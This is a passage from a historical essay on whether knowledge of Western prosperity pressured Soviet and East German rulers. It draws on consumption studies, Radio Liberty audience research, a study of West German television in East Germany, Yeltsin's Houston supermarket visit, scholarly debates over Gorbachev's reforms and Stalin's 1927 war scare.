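Missile defence occupied a few thousand officials and engineers, but Western living standards could matter to anyone who heard about them. The party had invited the comparison in 1961 by promising abundance. Such comparisons constrain rulers only if people know roughly how foreigners live, mind the difference and respond in ways the rulers cannot ignore. There is good evidence that many Soviet citizens knew something about Western life, but much less evidence that this knowledge changed how their leaders treated them.

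### The gap in consumption

Gertrude Schroeder and Imogene Edwards made the standard comparison in *Consumption in the USSR* (1981), a study for the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress. They compared the prices of similar Soviet and American goods and services, then used the price ratios to value each country's consumption in the other's currency. In 1976 the average Soviet citizen consumed about 43% as much as the average American in dollar prices and about 28% as much in rouble prices. The geometric mean of the two figures is 34%.

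Soviet consumers came closest to the American level in education, at about three-quarters. They had a little over half as much food, drink and tobacco as Americans, and about two-fifths as much clothing and similar goods. For durable goods such as cars, and for household services, the figure was under a fifth.

The émigré economist Igor Birman argued in *Personal Consumption in the USSR and the USA* (1989) that such estimates were too generous to the Soviet Union because they allowed too little for poor quality and for goods shoppers could not find. If a Soviet coat lasts half as long as the American coat it is matched with, a price comparison counts it at twice its worth, and prices do not include the hours buyers spent in queues. The true figure was therefore probably below 34%, though nobody can say exactly how far below.

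Soviet citizens could also compare their lives with their own past, and by that measure living standards had improved. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Soviet Life* (1985), consumption per head had grown by 3.4% a year since 1950, roughly tripling. By 1981 about 65% of Soviet households had a refrigerator. Schroeder, whom the magazine quotes, still called Soviet living standards "drab and essentially primitive by Western standards", and added that they compared badly with those in much of Eastern Europe. A Soviet tourist could therefore find fuller shops in other communist countries, and might conclude that the Soviet government was running socialism badly rather than that capitalism was better.

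### An exhibition and a radio audience

In the summer of 1959 the US government held an exhibition of American life in Sokolniki Park in Moscow, with cars, kitchens, free Pepsi-Cola and a furnished model house. About 2.7 million people came in six weeks. Vice-President Richard Nixon told Khrushchev that an American steelworker could afford the house. Khrushchev replied that new Soviet homes had the same equipment and that his country would reach the American level in another seven years. The Soviet news agency said the house was no more a typical worker's home than the Taj Mahal was, and most visitors could not check who was right.

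Foreign radio reached far more people. R. Eugene Parta directed audience research for Radio Liberty, a US-funded station that broadcast to the Soviet Union in local languages. His researchers could not conduct surveys inside the country, so they interviewed Soviet citizens travelling abroad. Parta (2007) draws on more than 50,000 of these interviews from 1972 to 1990.

The people whom the Soviet state allowed to travel were not typical, so Parta's team used a computer simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to project their answers onto the whole population. As an invented example of the basic correction, suppose 80% of the travellers have higher education and 40% of those listen to Western radio, while only 10% of the other travellers do. The listening rate among travellers is then 34%. If only 20% of the whole population has higher education, the projected rate for the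 country is 16%. This corrects for having too many graduates in the sample, but not for any difference between graduates who were allowed to travel and those who stayed at home.

By these estimates, Western stations together reached about a quarter of Soviet adults in an average week from 1978 to 1990, or some 50 million people. Voice of America, the US government's station, had the largest audience until 1989, at around 15%. Party members listened about as much as everyone else, and listeners passed on what they heard. Parta's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (2007) calculates that the average listener tuned in 2.2 times a week in 1980 and 3.4 times in 1989.

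The figure of a quarter is probably about right for the 1980s. Radio Liberty had an interest in reporting a large audience, and Parta recalls in *Under the Radar* that the figures helped it survive attacks from members of Congress and US officials. But surveys inside the Soviet Union gave similar results once Western organisations could commission them, and so did material from Soviet archives. The earliest estimates, from 1970 to 1972, rest on only about 2,000 interviews and look too high.

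Western radio had a large Soviet audience, but listeners mainly wanted information that their own media left out, not necessarily news about Western shops. The weekly audience fell from 25.6% to 18.9% between 1985 and 1986, as Soviet journalism became livelier.

The Soviet government's jamming of foreign radio also suggests that its leaders worried more about what citizens heard about the Soviet Union than about what they heard about America. It jammed Radio Liberty, which concentrated on Soviet affairs, without a break from 1953 to November 1988. Voice of America carried much more about American life, yet the government stopped jamming it in 1963, 1973 and 1987, when relations with Washington improved. Soviet leaders did take the threat from broadcasts seriously, since by the height of the Cold War jamming them cost considerably more than making them.

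### The West in the imagination

People also picked up impressions of the West from imported clothes, foreign films and the few who had been there. In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006), the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, describes how young people copied rock records, wore jeans when they could get them and displayed empty Western beer cans and cigarette packets at home. They assembled what he calls the "Imaginary West" from music, labels and stories, and few of them expected to see the real one.

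Most of these young people were not dissidents. They went to meetings of the party's youth league, voted for resolutions they had hardly listened to, and went home and listened to their records. Yurchak quotes letters from a young man in the 1970s who loved British rock and sincerely believed in communism. The state had itself encouraged some of this interest in foreign culture by making short-wave radios, teaching foreign languages and praising international culture.

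Yurchak relied on interviews, letters and diaries, many from educated city people, so we cannot tell from his book how common each attitude was. But it shows that a person could admire Western things without drawing a political conclusion. Yurchak argues that most people expected the system to last forever but were not surprised when it ended. If he is right, their interest in the West put little direct pressure on the leadership while the system lasted, though it may have left people with less reason to defend the system in 1991.

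### What could disappointed people do?

Soviet citizens could not vote the Politburo out, but they did work less, buy goods illegally and stop believing what officials told them. The leaders responded by spending more on consumers. It is hard to say how much of this had to do with the West.

A well-known Soviet joke went, "They pretend to pay us and we pretend to work." In 1983, under Andropov, police stopped people in shops, cinemas and bathhouses to ask why they were not at their jobs. Many were in the shops because goods were scarce and might be gone by evening. These shortages gave workers a reason to slip out, and a reason not to work for extra roubles they could not spend, whether or not they had ever heard a foreign broadcast.

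Illegal trade was more clearly connected with the West. Black-market dealers bought jeans, records and currency from foreign visitors and resold them at a large profit. The state also ran special shops, called Beryozka, that sold imported and scarce goods to people with foreign currency or special certificates, which publicly confirmed that ordinary roubles were second-rate. Despite the demand for these goods, the authorities punished some dealers severely. In 1961, at Khrushchev's urging, the courts retried the currency dealer Yan Rokotov and two others under a new law, and the state shot them. Later governments tolerated more small trading, which may have helped those governments, because people who could get jeans through a friend had less need for the state to make good ones.

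Maury Lisann tried to estimate public distrust from fragmentary evidence in Soviet publications. A Hoover Institution text quotes his conclusion that 20–30% of the population, and perhaps more, doubted all Soviet sources of information. Foreign radio gave these people a way to check the official news. It also attracted people who already doubted that news, so listening may have been as much a result of cynicism as a cause.

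Spending on consumers is the best place to look for pressure on Soviet rulers to share wealth with citizens. From the early 1970s the Soviet Union bought large amounts of foreign grain, partly to feed livestock so that people could eat more meat. Aron reports in *In Search of a Historic Yeltsin* that when Nikolai Ryzhkov became prime minister in 1985, he was stunned to learn that the country imported almost everything of quality, including grain and medicines.

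Soviet leaders had a reason for these purchases that did not depend on the West. In June 1962 the government raised meat and butter prices, workers in the southern city of Novocherkassk went on strike, and troops killed more than twenty people. The state then kept its meat prices unchanged for almost three decades, at growing expense. In Poland, price rises set off riots that brought down the party leader in 1970. A government without a foreign rival could have learned from these events that raising food prices risks unrest.

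Even this pressure was limited. The CIA's *USSR: Policy Toward the Consumer*, from late 1983, judged that Andropov's leadership did not see rapid improvements in consumption as urgent and could do little to achieve them without taking money from defence or industrial investment. Soviet leaders could see Western affluence as clearly as ever in 1983, but they still gave households a lower priority than defence and industry.

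### West German television in East Germany

None of this evidence separates the effect of seeing the West from other causes of discontent. East Germany allows a better test, because geography determined who could watch Western television. Most East Germans could receive West German channels, in their own language, and 85–90% watched regularly. Distance and hills cut off most of the Dresden district in the south-east, nicknamed the "valley of the innocent".

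Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this accident of geography to measure how Western television affected support for the communist government. An East German institute for youth research had surveyed 3,564 people in eight districts, with an average age of 23, between November 1988 and February 1989, within a year of the fall of the Berlin Wall. Respondents filled in unmarked forms in groups and put them into a sealed urn so that they would feel safe answering honestly. In Dresden, 64% never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

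Kern and Hainmueller compared Dresden with the other districts rather than viewers with non-viewers, because people who disliked the government might have chosen to watch more West German television. Among people who answered the question, about 98% outside Dresden watched at least occasionally, compared with about 32% inside it, a difference of 66 percentage points. Suppose average support for the government is 0.13 points higher outside Dresden. If television is the only relevant difference, the 0.13 points must come from the 66% who watched because of where they lived, so the average effect on them is 0.13 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.20.

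The table gives the results on a scale from 1 (fully disagree) to 4 (fully agree). The last column also adjusts for age, sex, education, income and other personal differences.

| Statement | Viewers minus non-viewers | Estimated effect of Western television |
|---|---|---|
| I am convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| I feel closely attached to East Germany | −0.01 | +0.26 |
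| Political power is exercised in ways consistent with my views | −0.01 | +0.19 |

Western television made young East Germans somewhat more favourable to their government. The three estimated effects are all statistically significant, although the simple differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Kern and Hainmueller describe the increase as 11–15%, but dividing the effects by the average answers on the 1-to-4 scale gives only 7–9%. An earlier survey, from 1984, produced effects of similar size.

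Their explanation is that people watched for entertainment, which made a dull life easier to bear. Western television raised satisfaction with leisure activities by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale. They also tested whether reports of Western crime and unemployment had made capitalism less appealing to viewers. Viewers felt about 0.17 points less attached to West Germany, but the difference could be due to chance.

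Applications to leave the country are consistent with the survey. Applicants risked losing their jobs, so applying was a credible sign of discontent. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, the highest rate of the eight districts. Within the district, counties with no Western television averaged 6.03 a year from 1985 to 1988, compared with 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception. Television was clearly not the only influence, since East Berlin had excellent reception and a rate of 11.8.

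The East German authorities changed their minds about Western television too. In 1961 party youth squads had torn down roof aerials that pointed west. By the late 1980s towns were putting up illegal satellite dishes, and when the postal authorities ordered Weissenberg to remove one, local party officials objected that residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials had reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to keep the dish, but the Politburo lifted nearly all restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

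The weakest point in the study is the assumption that Dresden differed from the other districts only in lacking Western television. Kern and Hainmueller checked 24 social and economic measures, from housing to air pollution, and the results of the 1946 elections, and found nothing unusual about Dresden. East Germans also rarely moved house, so keen viewers had not left the district. Another problem is that people in Dresden knew almost everyone else could watch, and complained to the authorities. Some of the measured effect may therefore be resentment at missing out. If so, a government that kept Western television from the whole country would not have lost as much support as the estimates imply.

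Kern and Hainmueller's study measures only what Western television added to people's existing knowledge of Western prosperity, because residents of Dresden could hear Western radio and many had relatives in the West. Hyll and Schneider (2012), in *The Causal Effect of Watching TV on Material Aspirations*, used the same regional differences in reception and found that Western television made East Germans want more material goods. Together, the two studies suggest that people can want what they see abroad without turning against their own rulers.

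The government that these young people supported a little more strongly fell within a year. Buhl, in *Window to the West*, argues that West German television contributed to its fall. After a Politburo member announced new travel rules in November 1989, West German news programmes explained what they meant, and East Berliners began to gather at the Wall. But Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests?*, found no evidence that Western television was important in mobilising that autumn's protests. These findings are compatible, because broadcasts can prompt people to gather on one night without having caused their discontent.

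### Would the result hold for the Soviet Union?

Soviet citizens heard about the West mostly from radio programmes that were made for political effect and subject to jamming. Parta found that they listened mainly for information and secondarily for entertainment. This is nearly the reverse of why East Germans watched Western television, so an escapist effect is less likely. But Parta warns that his method may have influenced this finding, which differs somewhat from what Soviet researchers found. People interviewed by a stranger while abroad may prefer to say that they listen to the news.

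Most Soviet listeners also had no equivalent of West Germany, a richer neighboring country that shared their language and would accept them as citizens. An East German who envied the West could apply to move there. For a Russian in Sverdlovsk, the comparison was more remote and there was less chance of acting on it. This could have made Western prosperity less disturbing to Soviet citizens, or made those who cared about it more frustrated.

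The East German study weakens the common argument that Western radio made Soviet listeners liberal. By Parta's account, people with liberal views listened the most, but they may have held those views before they tuned in. In East Germany, a similar kind of self-selection was strong enough to hide West German television's positive effect on support for the government. Nobody has found a Soviet region that, like Dresden, lacked reception and could be used to settle the question for radio.

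Yurchak's account suggests that Western music and clothes had much the same effect in the Soviet Union as Western television had in East Germany, making life more interesting without making people rebel. Foreign news about Soviet affairs may have done more damage. Parta credits it with spreading alternative accounts of the war in Afghanistan and the Chernobyl disaster, about which the government had concealed or distorted the facts. These reports hurt the regime by exposing the truth about it, which did not require the West to be rich, and they came from foreign stations that the Soviet government could not close.

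### Yeltsin at the supermarket

On 16 September 1989 Boris Yeltsin, then a member of the new Soviet parliament, toured NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston and then stopped at a nearby Randall's supermarket. Looking over the fish and meat, he said, "Even the Politburo doesn't have this choice," and added that not even Gorbachev had it, according to an Associated Press report in The Battalion (1989).

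Other accounts are more dramatic. According to the *Houston Chronicle*, as quoted by PJ Media, Yeltsin told his companions that there would be a revolution if Soviet people saw such shops. His aide Lev Sukhanov later recalled that Yeltsin sat with his head in his hands on the plane to Miami, then said that the authorities "had to fool the people" and had restricted travel for that reason. Sukhanov thought it quite likely that the last of Yeltsin's Bolshevik beliefs collapsed after Houston (O'Malley, *Quote of the day*). But he published his recollections after Yeltsin's break with the party had become famous, when a sudden conversion made a better story than a gradual change.

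Yeltsin had turned against the party leadership well before he saw the Houston supermarket. He was a prominent supporter of reform as Moscow party chief from 1985, and he fell from that post in the autumn of 1987 (Colton 1988, *Moscow Politics and the El'tsin Affair*). In March 1989 he won a seat in parliament with 89% of the vote in Moscow. He left the party in July 1990, ten months after the Houston visit. The visit may have hardened his views or given him a vivid way to explain them.

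Yeltsin's astonishment is still informative because he had run Moscow and its food shops, and could read reports that ordinary citizens never saw. If an American supermarket surprised him, many senior officials probably knew that the West was richer but had no clear idea what that meant for an ordinary shopper. Soviet restrictions on travel and information had shielded leaders as well as citizens from the comparison.

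He also told reporters in Houston, in a remark that attracted less attention, that he favoured cutting the Soviet space programme because the country could not afford it, and that competition was making both superpowers spend more on space. So on the same afternoon that he measured Soviet shoppers' lives against Western ones and saw how badly they lived, he also attributed their situation partly to the rivalry with the West.

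Khrushchev had also visited an American supermarket, in San Francisco in September 1959, and went home still convinced that socialism would fill Soviet shops. By the time Yeltsin saw a similar store, the deadline for most of the 1961 promises had passed. He was already in conflict with the leadership and had voters who would support him against it.

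## Was it Western competition that moved Soviet leaders to reform?

Khrushchev and Yeltsin visited similar American shops and drew opposite conclusions, so knowing that the West was ahead did not determine what a Soviet leader would do about it. Scholars disagree about how much choice Gorbachev had. Some think the cost of competing left him few options, while others think that most Soviet leaders in his place would have acted quite differently. They are often explaining different decisions, either his cuts to the armed forces and to Soviet commitments abroad, which political scientists call retrenchment, or his decision to allow open debate and contested elections at home.

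### Decline, empire and isolation

In explaining the retrenchment, Brooks and Wohlforth count only economic pressures, which they define as the costs of continuing the old foreign policy.

One of these pressures was relative decline. Britain had a similar problem before the First World War, when its economy grew about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than Germany's, and it reacted strongly by reducing its commitments and seeking better relations with its rivals. The Soviet Union was falling behind the United States slightly faster than that. Its leaders also had less reason for hope, because the countries gaining on it were mostly allied against it, while Britain could hope that its rivals would hold one another back.

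The cost of the Soviet position abroad was also rising, and the CIA estimated that it more than doubled between 1970 and 1982. Moscow sent oil, gas and raw materials to its East European allies and received goods in return, many of them too poorly made to sell in the West. These supplies cost more and more to extract because the Soviet Union had used up most of its easily reached deposits. Meanwhile, the allies' growth fell from about 3.2% a year in the 1970s to 0.9% in 1981–85.

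Brooks and Wohlforth added the third pressure, isolation from global production, to the debate. Western and Japanese companies were increasingly sharing the cost of research and spreading production across several countries. One study of information technology and biotechnology counted 6.5 new partnerships between firms a year in 1970–75 and 271 a year in 1984–87. Soviet industry had no part in this and had to develop nearly everything inside the Eastern bloc. This helps explain why Gorbachev did not just hold down consumption and spend more on technology, as earlier Russian rulers had. He legalised foreign investment in 1987 and allowed majority foreign ownership of joint ventures in December 1988. But Western governments would not relax their export controls for a country that threatened them, so he also had a commercial reason to make the Soviet Union less threatening.

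The order of Gorbachev's decisions supports this account. He began by planning higher military spending, escalating the war in Afghanistan and sending more arms to allies in poorer countries, apparently because he expected faster growth to pay for it. He turned to much larger concessions in 1988, once it was clear that growth had not recovered. That December he announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million. The Politburo considered publishing the true defence burden to head off criticism at home. Gorbachev refused, because people who knew the figure would find the cuts absurdly small.

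If the Soviet economy had slowed just as much without any rival abroad, most of these pressures would not have existed. The leaders would have had nobody to fall behind, and much less reason to support a large army and a buffer of allied states. Some problems would have remained. Vadim Medvedev, a Politburo member under Gorbachev, recalled that the leadership assumed industrial growth had stopped by the early 1980s and real incomes had fallen. Life expectancy had also declined. A government without rivals might still have tried to repair the economy, but it would have had less reason to hurry and no arms race to escape.

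### What the hard-liners thought

Gorbachev might have found the costs unbearable only because he had already adopted liberal ideas. Brooks and Wohlforth test this by looking at hard-line officials who disliked those ideas. If ideas determined how people understood the economic trouble, these officials should have understood it differently and proposed another policy. Memoirs, and interviews from the late 1990s, indicate that most of them did not.

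| Official | Post under Gorbachev | View of the Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitry Yazov | Defence minister | The country "simply lacked the power" to oppose the NATO states |
| Sergei Akhromeyev | Chief of the General Staff, then Gorbachev's military aide | By the mid-1980s the economy could no longer support military confrontation |
| Igor Belousov | Head of the Military Industrial Commission | The economy was "nearly broken", so even a two-to-one disadvantage in an arms treaty was acceptable |
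| Vladimir Kryuchkov | Head of the KGB, the security police | The country was seriously behind in technology |
| Oleg Baklanov | Party secretary for the defence industry | Defence took less than 12% of output and was not a great burden |

These men had not become liberals. Yazov, Kryuchkov and Baklanov took part in the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev, and Akhromeyev hanged himself when it failed. They also blamed Gorbachev for the end of the Soviet Union, which gave them a motive to claim afterwards that it could have kept up. Only Baklanov claimed this, and he later allowed that the burden might have been 15%.

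One weakness of the test is that accepting a policy is easier than choosing it. Hard-liners could complain about particular concessions while Gorbachev took responsibility for the overall direction. Their testimony shows that they had no convincing plan for continuing the arms race as before, but it does not show that Yazov or Baklanov would have made the same cuts as general secretary.

### Officials who admired the West

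Robert English, an American political scientist who interviewed Gorbachev four times, gives more weight to ideas. America's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2001), a review of his book of the same name, summarises his argument. After Stalin's death, reform-minded officials and scholars gathered in research institutes that the state founded in the 1950s and 1960s. They came to see the West as a source of ideas for running their own country, and some later advised Gorbachev. Much of the thinking behind Gorbachev's foreign policy therefore predated the economic crisis of the 1980s.

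Some of these people knew the West firsthand. Aleksandr Yakovlev, who became Gorbachev's closest ally in the Politburo, had studied at Columbia University in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada, where Gorbachev visited him in 1983. *Disparaging Gorbachev, Distorting Perestroika* (English, 2022) reports that Gorbachev also led a review of the country's social and economic problems that year and sought out critical economists and sociologists. He was therefore collecting reform proposals two years before he took power.

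In *Mikhail Gorbachev*, the British political scientist Archie Brown (2021) makes the strongest claim for Gorbachev's personal importance. He studied the biographies, memoirs and private remarks of the other full members of the Politburo in March 1985, and concludes that none of them would have chosen democratisation. Many senior officials disliked it. When Gorbachev wanted to use the word "pluralism" in a speech in October 1987, Heydar Aliyev objected that it was a Western ideological term. Anatoly Lukyanov, a Central Committee secretary, said that the party would not share power with anyone.

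The American political scientist Jack Snyder (1988) thought that if Gorbachev's programme ran into trouble, Yegor Ligachev might impose a reduced version of it. Ligachev was the second-ranking Politburo member, and his views on relations with the West were close to Brezhnev's. The forecast was wrong, but Snyder made it without knowing how events would end, so it is useful evidence that harsher policies seemed possible in 1988.

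In this account the West still matters, but mainly as an example. The foreign leader to whom Gorbachev felt closest was Felipe González, the Socialist prime minister of Spain, a country that could hardly threaten the Soviet Union. A rich, free and unarmed West might have influenced Soviet reformers as much as the real one did, or even more, since hard-liners could not have called it dangerous. Without such a society to study, reformers would have had to rely on Soviet history. Gorbachev did start there. He admired the New Economic Policy, under which Lenin had allowed some private trade in the 1920s. That precedent could have inspired private shops and small firms, but it offered no model for free elections, because Lenin had kept the party's monopoly on power.

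### The exchange of 2002

English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, accused Brooks and Wohlforth of favouring economic explanations and neglecting the influence of the reformers around Gorbachev. He agreed that reform would not have begun without economic decline, and that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument against his opponents. But he thought decline had not forced the leaders to act. He argued that most of the old leadership was corrupt, took little notice of economic trends and would have muddled on indefinitely. In a passage quoted in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, he added that the Politburo faced nothing like the pressure on leaders of a pluralistic state in similar economic trouble.

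In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) replied that they had found retrenchment to be the most likely response to decline but had never called it inevitable. They also complained that English never said how probable the alternatives were. That complaint is fair, but they give no figure for retrenchment either. "Most likely" could mean 40% or 90%, and the lower figure would leave much more for Gorbachev's personality to explain.

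They also disagreed about whether any hard-liner had offered an alternative. English pointed to General Gareev, who recalled a plan that he and Marshal Ogarkov had favoured in Brezhnev's time to abandon Soviet clients in poorer countries, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching every American weapon. Brooks and Wohlforth noted that Gareev listed further measures in the same interview, including a smaller army and a reduced presence in Eastern Europe, and concluded that he was describing a hard-line version of retrenchment.

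Gareev's plan would have left the Soviet Union a leaner and better-armed superpower, whereas Gorbachev accepted in 1989 that Eastern Europe could have non-communist governments. The need to save money explains why both men wanted cuts, but it does not fully explain why Gorbachev went so much further. When Medvedev warned him in January 1989 of a coming crisis in Eastern Europe, Gorbachev replied, according to Brown, that the people there would "have to decide for themselves how they will live". Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that he wanted to let the region go. They think the leadership would happily have kept it if its citizens had not risen against their governments, but was no longer willing to sacrifice much to do so.

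English also suspected that officials such as Yazov had supported the cuts to protect their careers. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that Yazov, as minister, ordered a study of Russian military reforms since the early sixteenth century. He was most impressed by the large troop reduction after the Crimean War, which was part of Russia's modernisation. An official who cared only about pleasing his superior would have had little need to study reforms that old.

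The two sides ended the exchange closer than their tone suggests. Brooks and Wohlforth conceded that they should have distinguished the origins of the new ideas from their adoption as policy, since their evidence mainly concerns adoption. The reformers' ideas had circulated since the 1960s with little effect until rising costs made them persuasive to officials who had not shared them. Nuclear weapons probably helped as well. Campbell Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, criticises theorists on both sides for not making these weapons central. Because they already made an invasion very unlikely, Soviet leaders could give up allies and territory with less fear of attack.

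### Oil and half-finished reforms

Other explanations rely little on Western pressure. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), the historian Stephen Kotkin argued that the Soviet Union of the early 1980s was stagnant but stable, and could have continued for some time if its leaders had not tried to reform it. American Affairs likewise dates the start of the collapse to the mid-1980s at the earliest. According to the history website Not Even Past, Brown's *The Gorbachev Factor* describes a system that went from fairly stable decline into terminal crisis as Gorbachev changed it.

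Falling oil prices hurt the Soviet economy, but they cannot explain why Gorbachev began to reform. English names the fall in oil prices and the arms race as the two blows to the economy that Gorbachev inherited. But world oil prices fell by about half in 1986, when he had already been in office for nearly a year, and growth had been slowing since the 1960s, including the years when oil was expensive. The Soviet Union earned most of its Western currency from oil and gas and spent much of it on grain and machinery, so the fall in prices made reform harder to pay for. It would have done so even without a military rival, provided the Soviet Union still sold oil and bought grain abroad.

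The reforms themselves did damage. Gorbachev freed state enterprises from much of the central plan, but officials continued to fix most prices. Suppose a steel mill no longer has to supply a certain tractor factory, and the state price of steel is 100 roubles a ton. If a building firm offers scarce cement worth 150 roubles for each ton of steel, the mill's manager will supply the building firm first. Officials can no longer punish him for this, as they could under the old plan, and the fixed price keeps the tractor factory from offering more money, as it could in a market.

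Brown sees a contradiction between making the planned economy work better and replacing it with a market. Gorbachev accepted a market economy in principle only in 1990. The economist Nikolai Petrakov told the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, that the state committee on prices should be abolished. Ryzhkov replied, "You're right, but in a few years' time." Gorbachev had reason to hesitate, since freeing the prices of subsidised food would have made most people poorer at first.

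Output grew by 4.1% in 1986, thanks to a good harvest, and then by no more than about 2% in any of the next three years. Figures collected by Brooks and Wohlforth show that the state's finances worsened much faster.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget deficit, % of GDP | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 | 14 |
| Internal state debt, % of GDP | 20 | 22 | 36 | 43 | 55 |
| Balance of payments in Western currencies, $ billion | +0.6 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −3.7 | −11.8 (first half) |

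They use these figures to show how economic pressure forced growing concessions abroad. But by their own account, much of the deterioration followed from Gorbachev's failed attempt to speed up growth. The Soviet Union was short of money in 1989, but it had competed with the West for forty years without deficits like these. Western competition therefore explains less of the final retreat than the shortage of money does. The same half-finished reforms would have thrown the economy into disorder even if the Soviet Union had been the only great power.

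### Did the leaders lack the will to hold on?

The American economist Bryan Caplan (2010) thinks the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation of leaders "just weren't evil enough" to keep power, not because of poverty or corruption. He argues that the regime was most stable in the 1930s, when its leaders behaved worst. In his view, a leader like Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have stayed in office by killing a few million people, starting with active dissidents and going on to anyone who had ever visited the West.

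English admires Gorbachev for the restraint that Caplan mocks, but he partly agrees with Caplan about the facts. He puts the deaths in the Soviet break-up at perhaps 2,000, many of them in fighting between ethnic groups, compared with about 500,000 in Algeria's war of independence from France. He is certain there would have been far more bloodshed under any other Soviet leader. If he is right, the regime's foreign rivals had not taken away its means to resist for longer.

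However, Soviet leaders became less able to rule by force under Gorbachev. In 1985 the general secretary commanded an obedient army and police force. By August 1991 the country had elected parliaments, a much freer press and a popular Russian president, and the men who then tried to restore control by force gave up within three days. Caplan's claim is therefore more convincing for the start of Gorbachev's rule than for the end. It also concerns only staying in power. One of his readers objected that mass killing would not have made the country richer, so it would still have fallen behind in technology under a Stalin of the 1980s.

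Caplan also doesn't explain why the party chose such mild leaders. One possible reason is domestic. Robert Patman describes a generation that was better educated than its parents, had less experience of Stalinism, and by the early 1980s saw a general need for reform. He thinks Gorbachev "uncorked" the change more than started it. Schooling and the passing of time could have produced this generation without any foreign rival.

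Another answer is that comparison with the West weakened officials' faith in the Soviet system. Brooks and Wohlforth cite a review of two dozen memoirs in which loyal party men recall how evidence of Soviet decline weakened their morale and made them doubt their beliefs. Nearly all the reformers' memoirs mention the shock of learning about Western living standards or military technology. Officials who suspect their system has failed are more likely to hesitate before shooting people to defend it than officials who believe it is the future. Without a richer rival, the party could more easily have blamed the same shortages on bad weather or lazy managers, and it might have kept its confidence for longer. However, the memoirs date from after the collapse, when it was natural to remember having had doubts.

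### Cuts abroad and elections at home

The hard-liners' behavior can also help test whether competition forced domestic reform, although Brooks and Wohlforth did not use it that way. If the cost of rivalry had made elections necessary, officials who disliked elections should have reluctantly accepted them, as they did military cuts. Instead, several of them joined or helped the 1991 coup. The plotters' immediate aim was to stop a treaty that would have moved power from Moscow to the republics, so the coup was not only a reaction against elections. But Aliyev and Lukyanov had objected to pluralism in 1987, before the country was in danger of breaking up.

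Gorbachev's predecessors also responded to economic pressure with some restraint abroad, as over Poland in 1981, and Trachtenberg suggests that the essential change in Soviet foreign policy may have come before Gorbachev. But none of them moved towards free elections. China's leaders also governed a poor country with much richer rivals, and they introduced markets while keeping the party's monopoly on power.

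Rivalry could still have led to elections indirectly. English describes how ministries and local officials obstructed Gorbachev's economic reforms even after they had become law. A leader who needed growth to keep up with the West might have turned to voters for help against those officials. But Gorbachev could also have given up, or replaced the officials with obedient ones. Brown finds that Gorbachev made his programme more radical when he met stiff opposition in 1987 and 1988. In the summer of 1988 he persuaded a party conference to approve contested elections for a new parliament with real powers. Economic pressure gave him a reason to seek change, but his decision to do so through elections had more to do with his own convictions.

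Those elections strongly influenced when and how the country broke up. They gave nationalists in the republics a legal route to power and Yeltsin a base from which to challenge Gorbachev. In 1990 Yeltsin declared that Russian law took precedence over Soviet law, which encouraged other republics to do the same. Brown thinks most of the republics, though not the three Baltic states, might still have remained in a looser federation. Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, judges that internal difficulties and outside pressure made some large change in great-power relations almost unavoidable, but not the collapse of the Soviet Union.

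Outside pressure was also falling by then. In December 1989 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush met in Malta and held the first joint press conference by Soviet and American leaders. The Soviet Union dissolved two years later, when it had less to fear from the United States than at any time since the Second World War.

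## When did rivalry fail to discipline a regime, or make it harsher?

The Soviet government killed far more of its own people in the 1930s, when its leaders expected war, than in the 1980s, when they faced a much richer rival but were unlikely to be invaded. David Shearer's *Stalin and War, 1918-1953* links each wave of violent repression under Stalin to his expectation of war. These waves are the most extreme Soviet examples of the siege effect, the use of an outside threat to excuse harsh rule.

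### A war scare without a war

In May 1926 Józef Piłsudski, who had led Poland when it defeated the Red Army in 1920, took power in a coup. *In the Shadow of the War* (Whitewood, 2019) finds that Poland posed no credible military danger to the Soviet Union in the 1920s. Maksim Litvinov, the deputy head of the Soviet foreign ministry, twice told Stalin in early 1927 that there was no threat of war from Poland. But in May 1927 Britain broke off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union, and on 7 June a Russian monarchist shot the Soviet ambassador in Warsaw.

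The next day Stalin telegraphed that the police should treat prominent monarchists in Soviet prisons as hostages and shoot five or ten of them immediately. On 9 June the police shot twenty without trial. Velikanova (2013), in *The First Stalin Mass Operation (1927)*, counts at least 13,345 arrests over the next two months, probably mostly of peasants.

The leaders feared an invasion partly because they doubted that their own people would fight. Between June and August the political police recorded 7,269 cases of defeatist talk. At one village meeting, peasants told a party representative that once they were armed for a war, they would turn their weapons on the government, and most of those present applauded. The police had a motive to exaggerate, since alarming reports brought them money and staff, but private letters and party reports described a similar mood.

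Some historians think Stalin inflated the scare to get rid of opponents in the party. He had said in March that there would be no war that year, and in October he mocked the opposition's warnings as hysterics. But he wrote privately to his ally Vyacheslav Molotov that he felt "the hand of England" in the ambassador's murder. He probably believed that the capitalist countries would attack eventually, and also found the alarm useful.

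Foreign opinion may have restrained him slightly. British socialists protested against the shootings, and the Soviet foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, reported the foreign condemnation and proposed ending the repression. Velikanova thinks this criticism, and the fact that no war came, helped persuade moderates in the leadership to retreat. But the Politburo's immediate reason for ordering a halt on 30 June was that the prisons were full, and arrests continued through July.

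### "Fifty or a hundred years behind"

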